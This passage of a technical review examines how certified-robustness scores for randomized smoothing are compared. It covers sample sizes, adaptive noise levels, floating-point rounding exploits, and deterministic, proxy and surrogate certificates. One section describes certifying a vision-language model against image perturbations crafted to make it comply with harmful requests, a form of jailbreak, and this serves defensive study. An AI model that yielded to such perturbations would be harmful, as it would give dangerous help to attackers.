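| | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 49% | 88% |
| Four CIFAR-10 networks | 51–55% | 81–87% |
| Three ImageNet networks | 44–49% | 70–82% |

The formula gets the general trend right, but with 1,000 copies it is too optimistic for all seven networks. It assumes that every image loses about the same proportion of its radius. But by the paper's own approximation, the factor 1.64 should be about 1.6 for an image with p_A = 0.99 and 2.8 for one with p_A = 0.999. The images with the largest radii therefore lose a larger proportion than the formula predicts.

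The formula predicts an average loss and cannot replace the confidence bound for an individual image. It relies on a normal approximation in which the lower bound is p̂ − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of votes. If all the copies agree, p̂ is 1, the margin is zero and the radius is infinite. An image with p_A = 0.99 has a 37% chance of a unanimous vote from 100 copies, so certifying with this approximation would produce far too many false certificates. For the same unanimous vote, Clopper–Pearson gives a safe lower bound of 0.933. Seferis and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson for the certificates themselves, but their printed procedure takes the label and the count from the same copies, which can double the failure probability.

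They also predict that the certified accuracy falls by at most z/√n, or about 10 percentage points with 1,000 copies. This prediction assumes that p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 across the images, and it can be badly wrong at a particular radius. For the ImageNet network with σ = 0.5, the score at radius 1.5 is 29% with 100,000 copies. With 1,000 copies, the largest radius that can be certified is 1.23, so the score falls to 0%. The later *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of an even spread, but predicts only the average loss over many radii.

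The 2025 paper uses small samples to certify LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers text prompts about images. The attacker alters the image to make the model comply with a harmful request. The model writes an answer for each noisy copy of the image, and a second language model labels the answer harmful or harmless. There are then only two classes, so the usual certificate applies. With 100 copies, the average radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 copies and about half of the radius with 10,000.

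Small samples are much more useful here than for an ordinary image classifier. On four GPUs, certifying an image took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000. At that rate, 100,000 copies would take about an hour.

Seferis and colleagues prove that the certificate stays valid despite the second model's mistakes if that model errs less than half the time and is equally likely to err in either direction. If its errors are one-sided, the certificate covers only the second model's labels. Suppose 45% of the answers are truly harmless, and the second model labels a fifth of the harmful ones harmless but makes no other errors. It then labels 56% of all the answers harmless, so with enough copies the image gets a certificate even though most answers are harmful.

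*RRISE* (2026) reduces computation further by training a model to predict the radius, but a predicted radius does not carry the same kind of guarantee as a confidence bound.

### Three ways to make the comparison equal

Giving both certifiers the same n and α shows which one proves more from the same amount of sampling. This is the right way to compare two radius formulas, and it is easy to do because most papers still fix n in advance, as *Double Down on Defense* does. But two certifiers with the same n can need very different amounts of computation. An ensemble of ten networks may need a million network evaluations for 100,000 copies. Horváth and colleagues reduce the number of evaluations by running the full ensemble only on copies where a few of its members disagree.

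Someone with limited hardware will want to know which certifier gives the better result in the same computing time. Chen and colleagues answer this with their 250-minute comparison. The answer depends on the hardware and code as well as the method. In Voráček's experiment at radius 0.5, betting used 3.7 times fewer copies than the staged method but was only 2.6 times faster.

The third option is to fix the radius and the error rates, and compare how many copies each certifier needs. This is the natural test for methods that stop early. The error rates have to include missed images as well as false certificates. Otherwise a certifier could look efficient by abstaining after ten copies whenever the decision was difficult. Matching α alone doesn't prevent this, because α limits only false certificates.

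If two published scores used different values of n, readers can equalize n afterwards if the votes were saved in the order they were drawn. The first 10,000 of 100,000 votes give exactly the result that the certifier would have returned with the smaller sample. Cohen and colleagues' projections only approximate this result, because they assume that the vote shares stay the same.

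## Higher scores from certificates that do not hold

A comparison with matched sample counts is still unfair if one certifier's radii are wrong. Certified accuracy uses whatever radii a certifier returns, whether or not a proof supports them, so a faulty certifier can outscore a sound one. One known fault comes from choosing the noise level separately for each image, and another comes from floating-point rounding.

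### Choosing the noise after seeing the image

A single noise level σ is a compromise, because some images could get larger radii with more noise, while f recognises others only with less. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, therefore choose σ for each test image. They start from the σ used in training, estimate the radius from f's class scores on noisy copies, and repeatedly adjust σ to increase the estimate. They then certify the image in the usual way, with 100,000 fresh noisy copies at the chosen σ.

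On networks trained with ordinary noise, the new method raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet. Each figure is the best over several settings, and the new method had more to choose from because the number of adjustment steps also varied.

The estimate of p_A is valid because the final copies are fresh. But the radius theorem assumes the same σ at x and at x + δ. A deployed system that receives x + δ does not have x, so it runs the search again and may choose a different σ. Its answer would then come from a different smoothed classifier, which the certificate at x does not cover.

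A constructed example shows how this can go wrong. An image x has 3,072 values, and a rule tries σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 and keeps whichever gives the larger radius. Noise vectors have a length of about 13.9 at the first level and 27.7 at the second. The classifier f returns "dog" on every input within distance 20 of x. Beyond that distance, a flat boundary that passes 1.2 from x divides the inputs, and f returns "cat" on the side that contains x and "dog" on the other.

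With σ = 0.25, every noisy copy lands within distance 20, so the vote for "dog" is unanimous and the radius is 3.81σ, or 0.95. With σ = 0.5, every copy lands further out, so only the flat boundary matters. With 100,000 copies, the results are roughly:

| Input | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | The rule returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | dog, radius 0.95 | cat, radius 1.18 | cat, radius 1.18 |
| x moved 0.5 towards the boundary | dog, radius 0.95 | cat, radius 0.69 | dog, radius 0.95 |

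The rule certifies "cat" within a radius of 1.18 but returns "dog" at a point only 0.5 away. Each fixed-σ classifier gives the same label at both points, so the label changes only because the rule switches classifiers.

Súkeník and colleagues find the same fault in two other methods from 2021, Insta-RS and ANCER, and Lyu and colleagues find it in the optional test-time step of a third, UniCR. Without a valid proof, these methods' scores are no longer lower bounds on robustness, although the fault does not prove that labels change inside the radii they report.

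### Storing every certified region

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a later version of their paper and add a memory. The system stores the label and certified region of every input it has processed, and checks each new input against them:

- If the new input lies inside a stored region with a different label, it takes the stored label, and its own region shrinks to fit inside the stored one.
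- If it lies outside but the two regions overlap and have different labels, it keeps its label, and its region shrinks until the overlap is gone.
- Otherwise, the system stores the new label and region unchanged.

Stored regions with different labels then never overlap, so a later input inside a stored region always gets that region's label. However, labels now depend on the order in which inputs arrive. In the example, if x comes first, the system stores "cat" with radius 1.18, and the shifted copy also gets "cat". If the shifted copy comes first, the system stores "dog" with radius 0.95, and x also gets "dog".

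Alfarra and colleagues mention the order dependence but found no overlapping regions with different labels in any experiment. The order therefore did not affect their scores, and the memory changed none of the radii, so the repaired method scores exactly the same as the faulty one. They suggest that such overlaps were absent mainly because the distances between images are much larger than the radii.

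That explanation holds for clean test images, but an attacked copy lies inside the original's region by design. The evaluation stores the clean image first, which protects all later copies. An attacker usually submits an altered image whose original the system has never received, so the memory offers no protection. An ordinary smoothing certificate applies whether or not the system has received the original.

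The test-set score also doesn't measure the memory's drawbacks. Alfarra and colleagues note that the memory could work with arbitrary radii, and argue that large ones would lower accuracy because new images would fall inside old regions. This doesn't happen on a test set of widely separated images. Suppose test images with different predicted labels are always more than 6 apart. A memory could then give every image a radius of 3, and any network with 95% ordinary accuracy would score 95% certified accuracy at that radius, however easily an attacker could fool the network itself. The 47.8% therefore can't be compared with a score for a fixed σ, even though the memory makes its guarantee formally true.

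### Limiting how fast the noise may change

Súkeník and colleagues prove a guarantee that needs no memory. Let σ₀ be the noise level at x and σ₁ the level at x + δ. When the two differ, the worst base classifier has a spherical boundary instead of a flat one. It returns the wrong label inside a large ball centred beyond x + δ if σ₁ is smaller, and everywhere outside a ball if σ₁ is larger. The vote shares can then be computed from the noncentral chi-squared distribution, which describes squared distances from a fixed point under Gaussian noise.

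This worst case is severe in high dimension, because σ can be estimated almost exactly from the length of one noise vector. In 3,072 dimensions at σ = 0.5, only one noise vector in a thousand is shorter than about 26.6. A classifier that returns the wrong label on just those vectors has p_A = 0.999. At σ = 0.475, most noise vectors are that short, so the wrong label is the most common output even if the image has not changed.

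For N input values and σ₁ below σ₀, Súkeník and colleagues prove that no certificate is possible if

ln(σ₁²/σ₀²) + 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² < 2 ln(1 − p_A)/N

This gives an upper limit on how far σ may fall between x and any point that the certificate covers:

| p_A | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.4% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.99 | 7.6% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 9.2% | 4.7% | 0.6% |

The limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. Certifying a useful distance requires σ to change even less, because the move itself uses up part of the margin.

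Their condition on the noise rule is that, for some constant s (they write r) and any two inputs,

|ln σ(x₀) − ln σ(x₁)| ≤ s‖x₀ − x₁‖

At distance R from x, the noise level then lies between σ₀e^(−sR) and σ₀e^(sR). They prove that checking these two extremes is enough, so the certified radius is the largest R at which the correct label keeps its majority under both.

A normal approximation for large N shows what this costs:

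R ≈ σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A) / √(1 + 2Ns²σ₀²)

On CIFAR-10 with s = 0.01, the radius shrinks by about 0.4% at σ₀ = 0.12, 2% at 0.25 and 7% at 0.5. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, it would shrink by about two thirds at σ₀ = 0.5.

In their experiments, they based σ(x) on the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images, on the theory that isolated images tend to lie further from a decision boundary. With s = 0.01 or 0.02, this method beat constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25 but was generally worse at 0.5, which fits the approximation. The clearest gain was that certified accuracy fell more gradually at the end of the curve, because images given more noise can be certified at larger radii.

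Accuracy at radius 0 hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 with s = 0.01, it went from 85.1% to 85.2% at σ = 0.12, from 79.2% to 78.0% at 0.25, and from 67.4% to 67.3% at 0.5, and none of these differences is statistically significant. The average noise level was about 5% higher than in the constant-noise baseline, which by itself would increase some radii. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that varying σ seems to have limited potential. Numerical problems kept them from using the method on ImageNet.

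### Counting every noisy look at the image

Adaptive Randomized Smoothing (ARS), the method of Lyu and colleagues, allows much more adaptation because it includes the adaptive step in the guarantee. The system looks at the image in several steps, each of which adds Gaussian noise, and each step may depend on the noisy results of the earlier ones. If the steps use noise levels σ₁, …, σ_k, the radius is the ordinary one with

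1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²

This is the noise level that remains after averaging k independent noisy copies with the best weights, so letting later steps depend on earlier ones does not weaken the guarantee. A small change to x can shift the result of each step only slightly, and the proof adds up these shifts using a composition theorem from differential privacy.

The formula also shows why an uncounted search is a problem. If a system looks at 100 noisy copies at σ = 0.5 before classifying one more, its effective σ is about 0.05, and its radius is about a tenth of the radius calculated without counting the search.

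Lyu and colleagues defend in two steps against an ℓ∞ attacker, who may change every colour value by up to a fixed amount. With a total noise level of σ = 0.5, the first step might use σ₁ = 1, which leaves σ₂ = 0.577 for the second. A network turns the first noisy copy into a mask that gives each colour value a weight between 0 and 1. If the mask keeps only a quarter of the values, the largest change the attacker can make to the masked image, measured in ℓ2 length, is halved. The second step can then halve its noise to 0.289 with the same guarantee. The final classifier sees a weighted average of both noisy copies.

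The certified ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √N. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, it is 0.021, or about five of the 255 colour levels. Masking brings no such gain against an ℓ2 attacker, who could concentrate the whole perturbation on the values the mask keeps.

Lyu and colleagues report up to 15 points more standard accuracy than with constant noise on a CIFAR-10 benchmark they designed to test adaptation, and up to 7.7 points more on a task with photographs of faces. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose by at most 1.6 points, and the gain on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was similarly small. The large gains therefore come from tasks in which much of the image is irrelevant.

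### Rounding can reveal the original image

The radius theorem also assumes that the noise is continuous, so that the noisy copies of two nearby images cover the same space with slightly different densities. But computers store numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits, so stored values lie closer together near zero than near one. Adding a small noise value to a bright pixel discards the last digits of the noise, but adding it to a black pixel keeps them. The last digits of a noisy pixel can therefore reveal which value it came from.

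Voráček and Hein turned this into a classifier for a single pixel. It subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds 210/255 back, and returns class 1 if the result equals the input exactly. With σ = 0.5, all noisy copies of a pixel with value 210/255 pass this test, but only 46% of noisy copies of a black pixel do. The standard procedure certifies class 1 at 210/255 with a radius of at least 1.26, although the black pixel is only 0.82 away and belongs to class 0.

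The effect is much stronger when a classifier can check many pixels. At σ = 1, if two pixel values differ by 2/255, there can be a 1% chance that a noisy copy of one could not have come from the other. If 1,536 of an image's 3,072 values differ in this way, the probability that a noisy copy of the first image could also have come from the second is about 0.0000002. The votes at one image then carry almost no information about the other. On the CIFAR-10 test images, Voráček and Hein raised 512 values by one colour level each, a change of length below 0.09. This reduced the share of votes for the certified class from nearly 100% to at most 20%.

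Voráček and Hein then built a classifier that recognises 1,000 stored CIFAR-10 test images by their rounding patterns. It sorts the images into two groups of five classes and gets 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 with α = 0.001. But every one of them has an adversarial example within distance 1, so the true certified accuracy at radius 3 is zero. Voráček and Hein warn that a dishonest company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network. The system would behave normally on new images and get excellent certificates on any test set the company knew in advance.

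### What sound sampling costs

Their repair rounds every noisy value to one of the usual colour levels, extended beyond black and white to leave room for the noise, before passing it to f. The certificate therefore applies to a slightly different classifier, one that includes the rounding. Because only finitely many values remain, the repair can calculate their probabilities in advance with high-precision arithmetic and draw the noisy values directly from random integers, without adding floating-point noise to the image. With this repair, the one-pixel classifier gets a radius of only 0.6, which no longer reaches the black pixel.

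For ordinary networks, the two procedures give nearly the same scores. Voráček and Hein certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with three sets of networks at four noise levels each. The largest difference was 1.0 point, or five images, in favour of the sound procedure. Most differences were 0.4 points or less.

The time per image depends on whether the images share the same noise:

| Network | Copies | Standard | Sound, shared noise | Sound, new noise |
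|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Sharing the noise across images leaves each certificate's failure probability at α, but errors on different images are no longer independent. Theorem 6, the lower bound on the whole test-set score, assumes independence, so it does not apply. The union bound still applies, so a paper that shares noise should use that instead.

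### Rounding errors in the radius itself

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, studied a different problem, in which rounding makes the computed radius slightly too large. A linear classifier has an exact radius, so no label change should occur inside it. They found label changes inside the computed radius for about half of their random linear classifiers when they measured the perturbation in ordinary floating point, and for about 5% when they used a guaranteed upper bound on its length. They also attacked two neural network verifiers that give certificates without sampling. They found false certificates for 15.8% of the images they attacked with one verifier on an ordinary handwritten-digit network, and for 2.6% with the other on a network with a single hidden node and only positive weights in its hidden layer.

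These errors are usually too small to affect a comparison of scores. In one of their examples, the computed radius is 333.6087764918925 and the successful perturbation is shorter by one unit in the last decimal place. They also constructed cases with much larger errors, so subtracting a small fixed margin is not a safe fix. They instead use interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper bound through every calculation, and report the lower bound on the radius. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

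Jin and colleagues also report successful attacks on smoothed classifiers, but these probably result from sampling error instead. For each image, they tried 1,000 different perturbations and counted a success if any of them changed the majority vote. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result. They object that sampling error alone can change a vote, and that trying many perturbations makes this likely. Even with a true split of 60 to 40, at least one of 1,000 votes with 100 noisy copies each will almost certainly return the minority class.

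The success rates support this objection. At σ = 7, the rate was 21.1% with 100 copies and 4.8% with 10,000, and it also fell at the three other noise levels. More copies reduce sampling error but not rounding error. Jin and colleagues acknowledge they did not study how their success rate relates to the certificate's failure probability.

### Checking a certifier before comparing its score

The first check is what the complete system does when it receives only x + δ. The proof must cover every choice the system makes based on its input, including the noise level, any mask and any stored results. If the guarantee depends on the system having processed x first, the score does not measure protection against new attacked images.

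A reader with the code can also look for contradictions by running the complete certifier on x and on points inside its claimed region. If a point gets a certificate for a different label, at least one of the two certificates is false, but finding no such point does not prove that the certifier is sound. A sound certifier produces such a contradiction with probability at most 2α for any pair of inputs chosen in advance, so a search over many points needs a smaller α. Checking only whether the regions of different test images overlap, as Alfarra and colleagues did, is a much weaker test.

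For ordinary networks, the CIFAR-10 results suggest that rounding in standard sampling distorts a comparison very little. But if whoever built the classifier knew the test images and had a reason to inflate the score, the evaluator should use sound sampling, which takes almost no extra time when images share the noise.

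## Comparing guarantees of different kinds

A smoothing certificate can be false with a small probability α. A deterministic certificate has no such probability because it uses no random samples. Cohen and colleagues plotted both kinds together when they compared smoothing with a 2018 method by Wong and colleagues. Their plot shows certified accuracy for the older method and approximate certified accuracy for smoothing.

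For each layer of the network, the deterministic method constructs a convex region containing every output that the allowed perturbations could produce. It uses duality, a technique from optimization, to compute a lower bound on the correct label's lead over the other labels. If the bound is positive, no allowed perturbation can change the predicted label. Training raises this bound, which makes the network easier to certify.

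Wong and colleagues had released three small residual networks for CIFAR-10, each trained for a different radius. Their code only checks whether a given radius can be certified, so Cohen and colleagues searched for the largest radius that could be. For smoothing, they trained one base classifier with the same small architecture and another with 110 layers. An appendix describes a 20-layer base classifier instead, so it is unclear which networks the curves show. Both methods ran on all 10,000 test images.

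The 110-layer smoothed classifier did substantially better than all three deterministic networks at every radius, and the small smoothed classifier did better than them at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute the small classifier's advantage to training. Wong and colleagues had observed that their method regularizes networks so heavily that many weights become zero, whereas a base classifier for smoothing can use its full capacity.

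Mixing exact and approximate scores hardly affects this comparison, because correcting for false certificates lowers a score by about 0.2 points with 10,000 images and α = 0.001. The deterministic scores are also lower bounds, because the convex regions include outputs that no perturbation can produce.

### Same architecture, different classifiers

Using the same architecture for both methods rules out the possibility that smoothing won only because it had a bigger network. The models still differ, because Wong and colleagues trained theirs to tighten a bound, while Cohen and colleagues trained theirs to recognise noisy images. The comparison therefore tests each certifier together with its training method, and can't show which certifier would prove more about a given network.

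Even with the same weights, the two methods certify different functions. A deterministic certifier certifies f, the network itself, while a smoothing certifier certifies g, the majority vote of f under noise. For example, the earlier one-dimensional classifier f returns −1 between −0.613 and 0.613 and +1 elsewhere. At 0, f returns −1 and is robust up to distance 0.613. With σ = 1, g returns +1 at 0 and is robust at any distance. Both guarantees are correct, but neither applies to the other function.

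Cohen and colleagues prove that f and g are identical when f is a linear classifier with two classes. For deep networks, they can differ greatly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports an experiment with a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. Networks of this type usually label more than 90% of clean images correctly. After smoothing with σ = 0.5, the standard procedure returned the correct label for 8.4% of images.

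Comparing the certified accuracy of f with that of g is still fair as long as the claim is about which system to use. A user wants correct labels that an attacker can't change, and doesn't care which function supplies them.

### Radii in different units

For the comparison with Wong and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues divided all colour values by 0.225 to match the rival method. Elsewhere in the paper, they added the noise to the original image and rescaled the noisy image in the network's first layer, which kept the radii in ordinary colour units.

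Multiplying by 0.225 converts the settings of this comparison to those units:

| Quantity | Rescaled units | Ordinary units |
|---|---|---|
| Training radii of the three deterministic networks | 0.157, 0.628, 2.51 | 0.035, 0.141, 0.565 |
| Noise level σ for smoothing | 0.6 | 0.135 |
| Largest radius that smoothing can certify, 3.81σ | 2.29 | 0.51 |

Reading 0.628 as a radius in ordinary units would overstate the size of the perturbations by a factor of 4.4. Subtracting a constant from every colour value, by contrast, does not change distances. Cohen and colleagues put their warning about incomparable CIFAR-10 radii next to a comparison in which the preprocessing only subtracted 0.5. By their own description, the warning matters for the comparison with Wong and colleagues, not for that one.

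If the preprocessing divides each colour channel by a different number, a ball in the rescaled space becomes an ellipsoid in the original one. The safe way to convert the radius is to multiply it by the smallest divisor. For the usual CIFAR-10 values of 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010, this understates the radius in any direction by at most 1.5%.

Image size also matters, because the same ℓ2 radius is less impressive on a 224 × 224 photograph than on a 32 × 32 one. Suppose a classifier for small images has a certified radius of 0.5. We can build a classifier for images twice as wide and high by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels and passing the result to the small classifier. Averaging at least halves the ℓ2 length of any perturbation, so the new classifier has a certified radius of 1.0. Cohen and colleagues prove this for smoothed classifiers, and the argument also works for deterministic ones.

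### Lipschitz-bounded networks and denoisers on ImageNet

Many recent deterministic certifiers rely on a Lipschitz bound. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d moves its vector of class scores by at most Ld. The lead of the top score over any other can then shrink by at most √2·Ld, so the label is safe up to a distance of

lead / (√2·L)

With L = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a radius of 0.141, or 36/255. Papers on these networks often report their scores at this radius.

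Smoothing has the same structure. Cohen and colleagues mention a later theorem that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the base classifier is. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p_A) by that constant gives the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The constant is known in advance for both methods, but a Lipschitz-bounded network computes its lead in a single pass, while smoothing has to estimate p_A from thousands of passes.

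Another approach puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It cleans each noisy copy before the copy reaches the classifier, so the classifier needs no training on noise. The denoiser and classifier together serve as f, and the usual certificate applies.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* lists recent ImageNet scores for both approaches. The smoothed classifiers use σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, and the parameter counts for them are approximate:

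| Classifier | Parameters | Radius | Certified accuracy | Passes per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, deterministic | 1 billion | 0.14 | 40.3% | 1 |
| LipNeXt, deterministic | 2 billion | 0.14 | 41.2% | 1 |
| ResNet-50, smoothed | 26 million | 0.14 | 56.1% | 2,000 |
| Denoiser and BEiT-L, smoothed | 850 million | 0.25 | 55.2% | 10,000 |
| Denoiser and BEiT-L, smoothed | 850 million | 0.50 | 51.6% | 10,000 |

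The best deterministic score in 2023 was much lower, at 35.0% for a network called LiResNet. Smoothing is still about 15 points ahead at radius 0.14, even with a much smaller network from 2019. The smoothed scores come from 2,048 images and have a standard error of about one point, so chance can't explain the gap. Deterministic certification just as clearly needs less computation, although a pass through a network with two billion parameters takes more than a pass through ResNet-50.

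This approach can achieve higher scores than the denoiser rows show. Carlini and colleagues, who introduced this combination of denoiser and classifier, reported 71% at radius 0.5 in 2022. Training data may also contribute to differences between the rows, since BEiT-L is usually pretrained on about 14 million images, roughly ten times as many as in the standard ImageNet training set.

### Guarantees per input and on average

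The standard smoothing guarantee is a per-input guarantee. For every input x, whoever chose it,

P(the certificate at x is false) ≤ α

where the probability covers only the certifier's random noise. Several methods from 2026 avoid most of the sampling by offering an average guarantee instead:

P(the certificate at a randomly drawn x is false) ≤ α

In an average guarantee, the probability also covers the choice of x, and usually the choice of the images used to tune the method. A per-input guarantee implies an average one for any distribution of inputs. The reverse doesn't hold, because errors can concentrate on a few inputs.

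Suppose a system sorts images into ten equally common classes and has an average error limit of 5%. Out of 1,000 images, 100 show trucks. The limit allows 50 false certificates, all of which could be for trucks. The error rate would then be 50% for trucks but 5% overall, so the guarantee would still hold. If the system certifies 60 of the trucks, five out of six of those certificates would be false. A per-input limit of 5% would keep the expected number of false certificates among the 100 trucks to at most five.

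If a class makes up at most 5% of the inputs, every image in it may get a false certificate. On ImageNet, with 1,000 equally common classes, this could happen to 50 whole classes at once.

### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces most runs of the smoothing certifier with a cheap test, which it calls a proxy. The proxy adds noise to the image once, runs f, and approves the image if f's confidence exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from a calibration step:

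1. Collect 200 to 500 unlabelled images like those the system will receive.
2. Run the full smoothing certifier on each of them at the chosen radius r.
3. Run the proxy on each of them, and count the images that it approves although the certifier rejected them.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which this count plus one, divided by the number of images plus one, is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

Step 3 counts every possible mistake, because a valid certificate means that no perturbation within r can change the label. The limit in step 4 is below α because an attacker can also make the proxy more likely to approve. The proxy's decision is a function of a noisy image, so the smoothing theorem limits this increase. If the average approval rate on clean images is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ), it can't rise above α under attack.

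The guarantee is that the proxy has a probability of at most α of approving an attacked image whose label has changed, on average over calibration sets, future images and noise. The attacker can know the network and choose any perturbation within r, but cannot choose which clean images the system receives or know the noise in advance. The paper acknowledges that the error rate can exceed α for rare classes.

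The limit also explains how the method performs at larger radii. With ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the ImageNet results in percent were:

| Radius | Certified accuracy, smoothing | Certified accuracy, proxy | Error limit on clean images | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 56.8 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.14 | 56.1 | 48.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 53.6 | 41.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 47.6 | 28.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
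| 0.75 | 41.1 | – | 0.08 | – |

At radius 0.75, the proxy can't certify anything with 500 calibration images. Even if it makes no mistakes, the fraction in step 4 is at least 1/501, or 0.2%, which is above the limit of 0.08%. Meeting that limit would take about 1,200 calibration images. A variant that draws up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image avoids this problem. With the denoiser and BEiT-L, it approved 39% of images at radius 0.75.

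The certification step needs one pass instead of 1,950. The label still comes from a vote of 50 noisy copies, so the whole process takes 51 passes instead of 2,000, about 39 times fewer. A second way to use the proxy is to run the full certifier only when the proxy rejects an image. At radius 0.14 this takes 829 passes on average, 2.4 times fewer than the full certifier alone.

One remedy for uneven errors would be to calibrate on each class separately and apply the strictest threshold to every image. At radius 0.5, that would require at least 244 labelled images per class, or 244,000 for ImageNet.

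### A learned surrogate

*RRISE* trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote. For every training image, the method first runs f on 10,000 noisy copies and records each label's share of the votes. The surrogate learns to predict these shares from the clean image. In use, it returns a label and an estimate q of that label's share in one pass.

The estimate may be too high, so a calibration step subtracts a safety margin. For each calibration image, the method computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the true share and records how far q exceeds it. The margin δ is a high quantile of these differences, and the certified radius is

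σΦ⁻¹(q − δ)

For a randomly drawn image, the radius is valid with probability at least 1 − β − γ, where β is the failure probability of the Clopper–Pearson bound and γ is the share of images for which the margin may be too small. This is an average guarantee. The surrogate uses no noise, so if its radius is wrong for an image, it is wrong every time, and an attacker who finds such an image can keep using it.

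The main experiments set β + γ to 0.25, which allows a quarter of the radii to be false. They also set α to 0.25 for ordinary smoothing to make the comparison equal. But the two methods react very differently to a stricter limit. Since q can't exceed 1, no radius can exceed σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ). The margins reported in *RRISE* imply these largest radii:

| Allowed failures | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | CIFAR-100, σ = 0.10 | Tiny ImageNet, σ = 0.10 |
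|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.19 | none | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.06 | none | none |

With ordinary smoothing, tightening α from 25% to 1% reduces the certified radius very little. If 99% of 10,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image get the same label, the radius shrinks from about 0.575 to 0.560.

The main reported result is that the surrogate's certified accuracy at radius 0 is within 0.84 points of ordinary smoothing's. On CIFAR-100, for example, the surrogate scores 33.9% and smoothing scores 34.8%. However, the 33.9% stays the same at every calibration level. At the 1% level, the margin δ is 0.76, so q − δ is at most 0.24. No image can reach the required 0.5, so the certified accuracy should be zero. The reported figure seems to be the surrogate's ordinary accuracy, in which case the close match is little evidence about its certificates.

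*RRISE* also reports scores 1.2 to 1.9 times those of an earlier surrogate method on the two harder datasets. This advantage comes from the starting weights, because the main comparison starts the earlier method from random weights and the new one from the weights of f. When both start from the weights of f, the earlier method scores higher, with 40.0% against 33.9% on CIFAR-100 and 29.1% against 27.4% on Tiny ImageNet.

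Preparing the training data for CIFAR-10 takes 500 million passes through f. With that preparation included, the surrogate uses less total computation than smoothing with 10,000 copies per image after about 50,000 images, and less than two methods with adaptive sample sizes after about 200,000.

### Laplace-bridged smoothing

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces the noisy passes with a calculation. The method treats the network as linear near the image, so Gaussian noise produces approximately Gaussian class scores, with a spread that can be calculated from a formula. It converts the distribution of these scores into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. It then draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and puts the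 Clopper–Pearson bound on this frequency into the usual radius formula.

The Clopper–Pearson bound covers only the error from drawing a finite number of Dirichlet samples, not the difference between the Dirichlet frequency and the true p_A.

The paper proves that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one derived from Gaussian scores when the scores vary little. The theorem includes a constant that the method never calculates, and it doesn't cover the error from the linear approximation. That approximation is meant for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 a typical noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has length about 28. The method therefore has no proven guarantee for g, either per input or on average.

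The paper's own results suggest that the error is large. For networks trained without noise, with σ = 0.5, it reports these scores in percent:

| Radius | Required p_A | CIFAR-10, sampling | CIFAR-10, Laplace | ImageNet, sampling | ImageNet, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 85.4 | 0.4 | 67.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.8 | 81.1 | 0.2 | 58.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.0 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 46.5 |

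Both methods produce claims about p_A, which sampling measures directly. If both columns for a dataset describe the same network and images, as they appear to, the two methods' results contradict each other. According to the Laplace method, f gives the correct label to at least 84% of the noisy copies for 81.1% of the CIFAR-10 images, but sampling puts that share of images at 0.8%. The paper presents the higher scores as stronger robustness.

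The method builds a new linear approximation around each image it receives, so the certificate can't be read as a statement about the approximation either. Choosing σ separately for each image fails for the same reason.

The faster certification is useful only if its certificates are correct. It took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, it took 1.4 seconds instead of 691 with one of the smaller networks.

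### When an average guarantee is enough

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* makes a reasonable case for accepting average guarantees in some settings. Running thousands of passes per input often takes too much compute, especially with a large model, and the realistic alternative may be no certificate at all. Its suggested uses are auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness over time, and deciding which inputs need the full certifier. A known rate of mistakes may be acceptable in these uses, where nobody relies on any single certificate.

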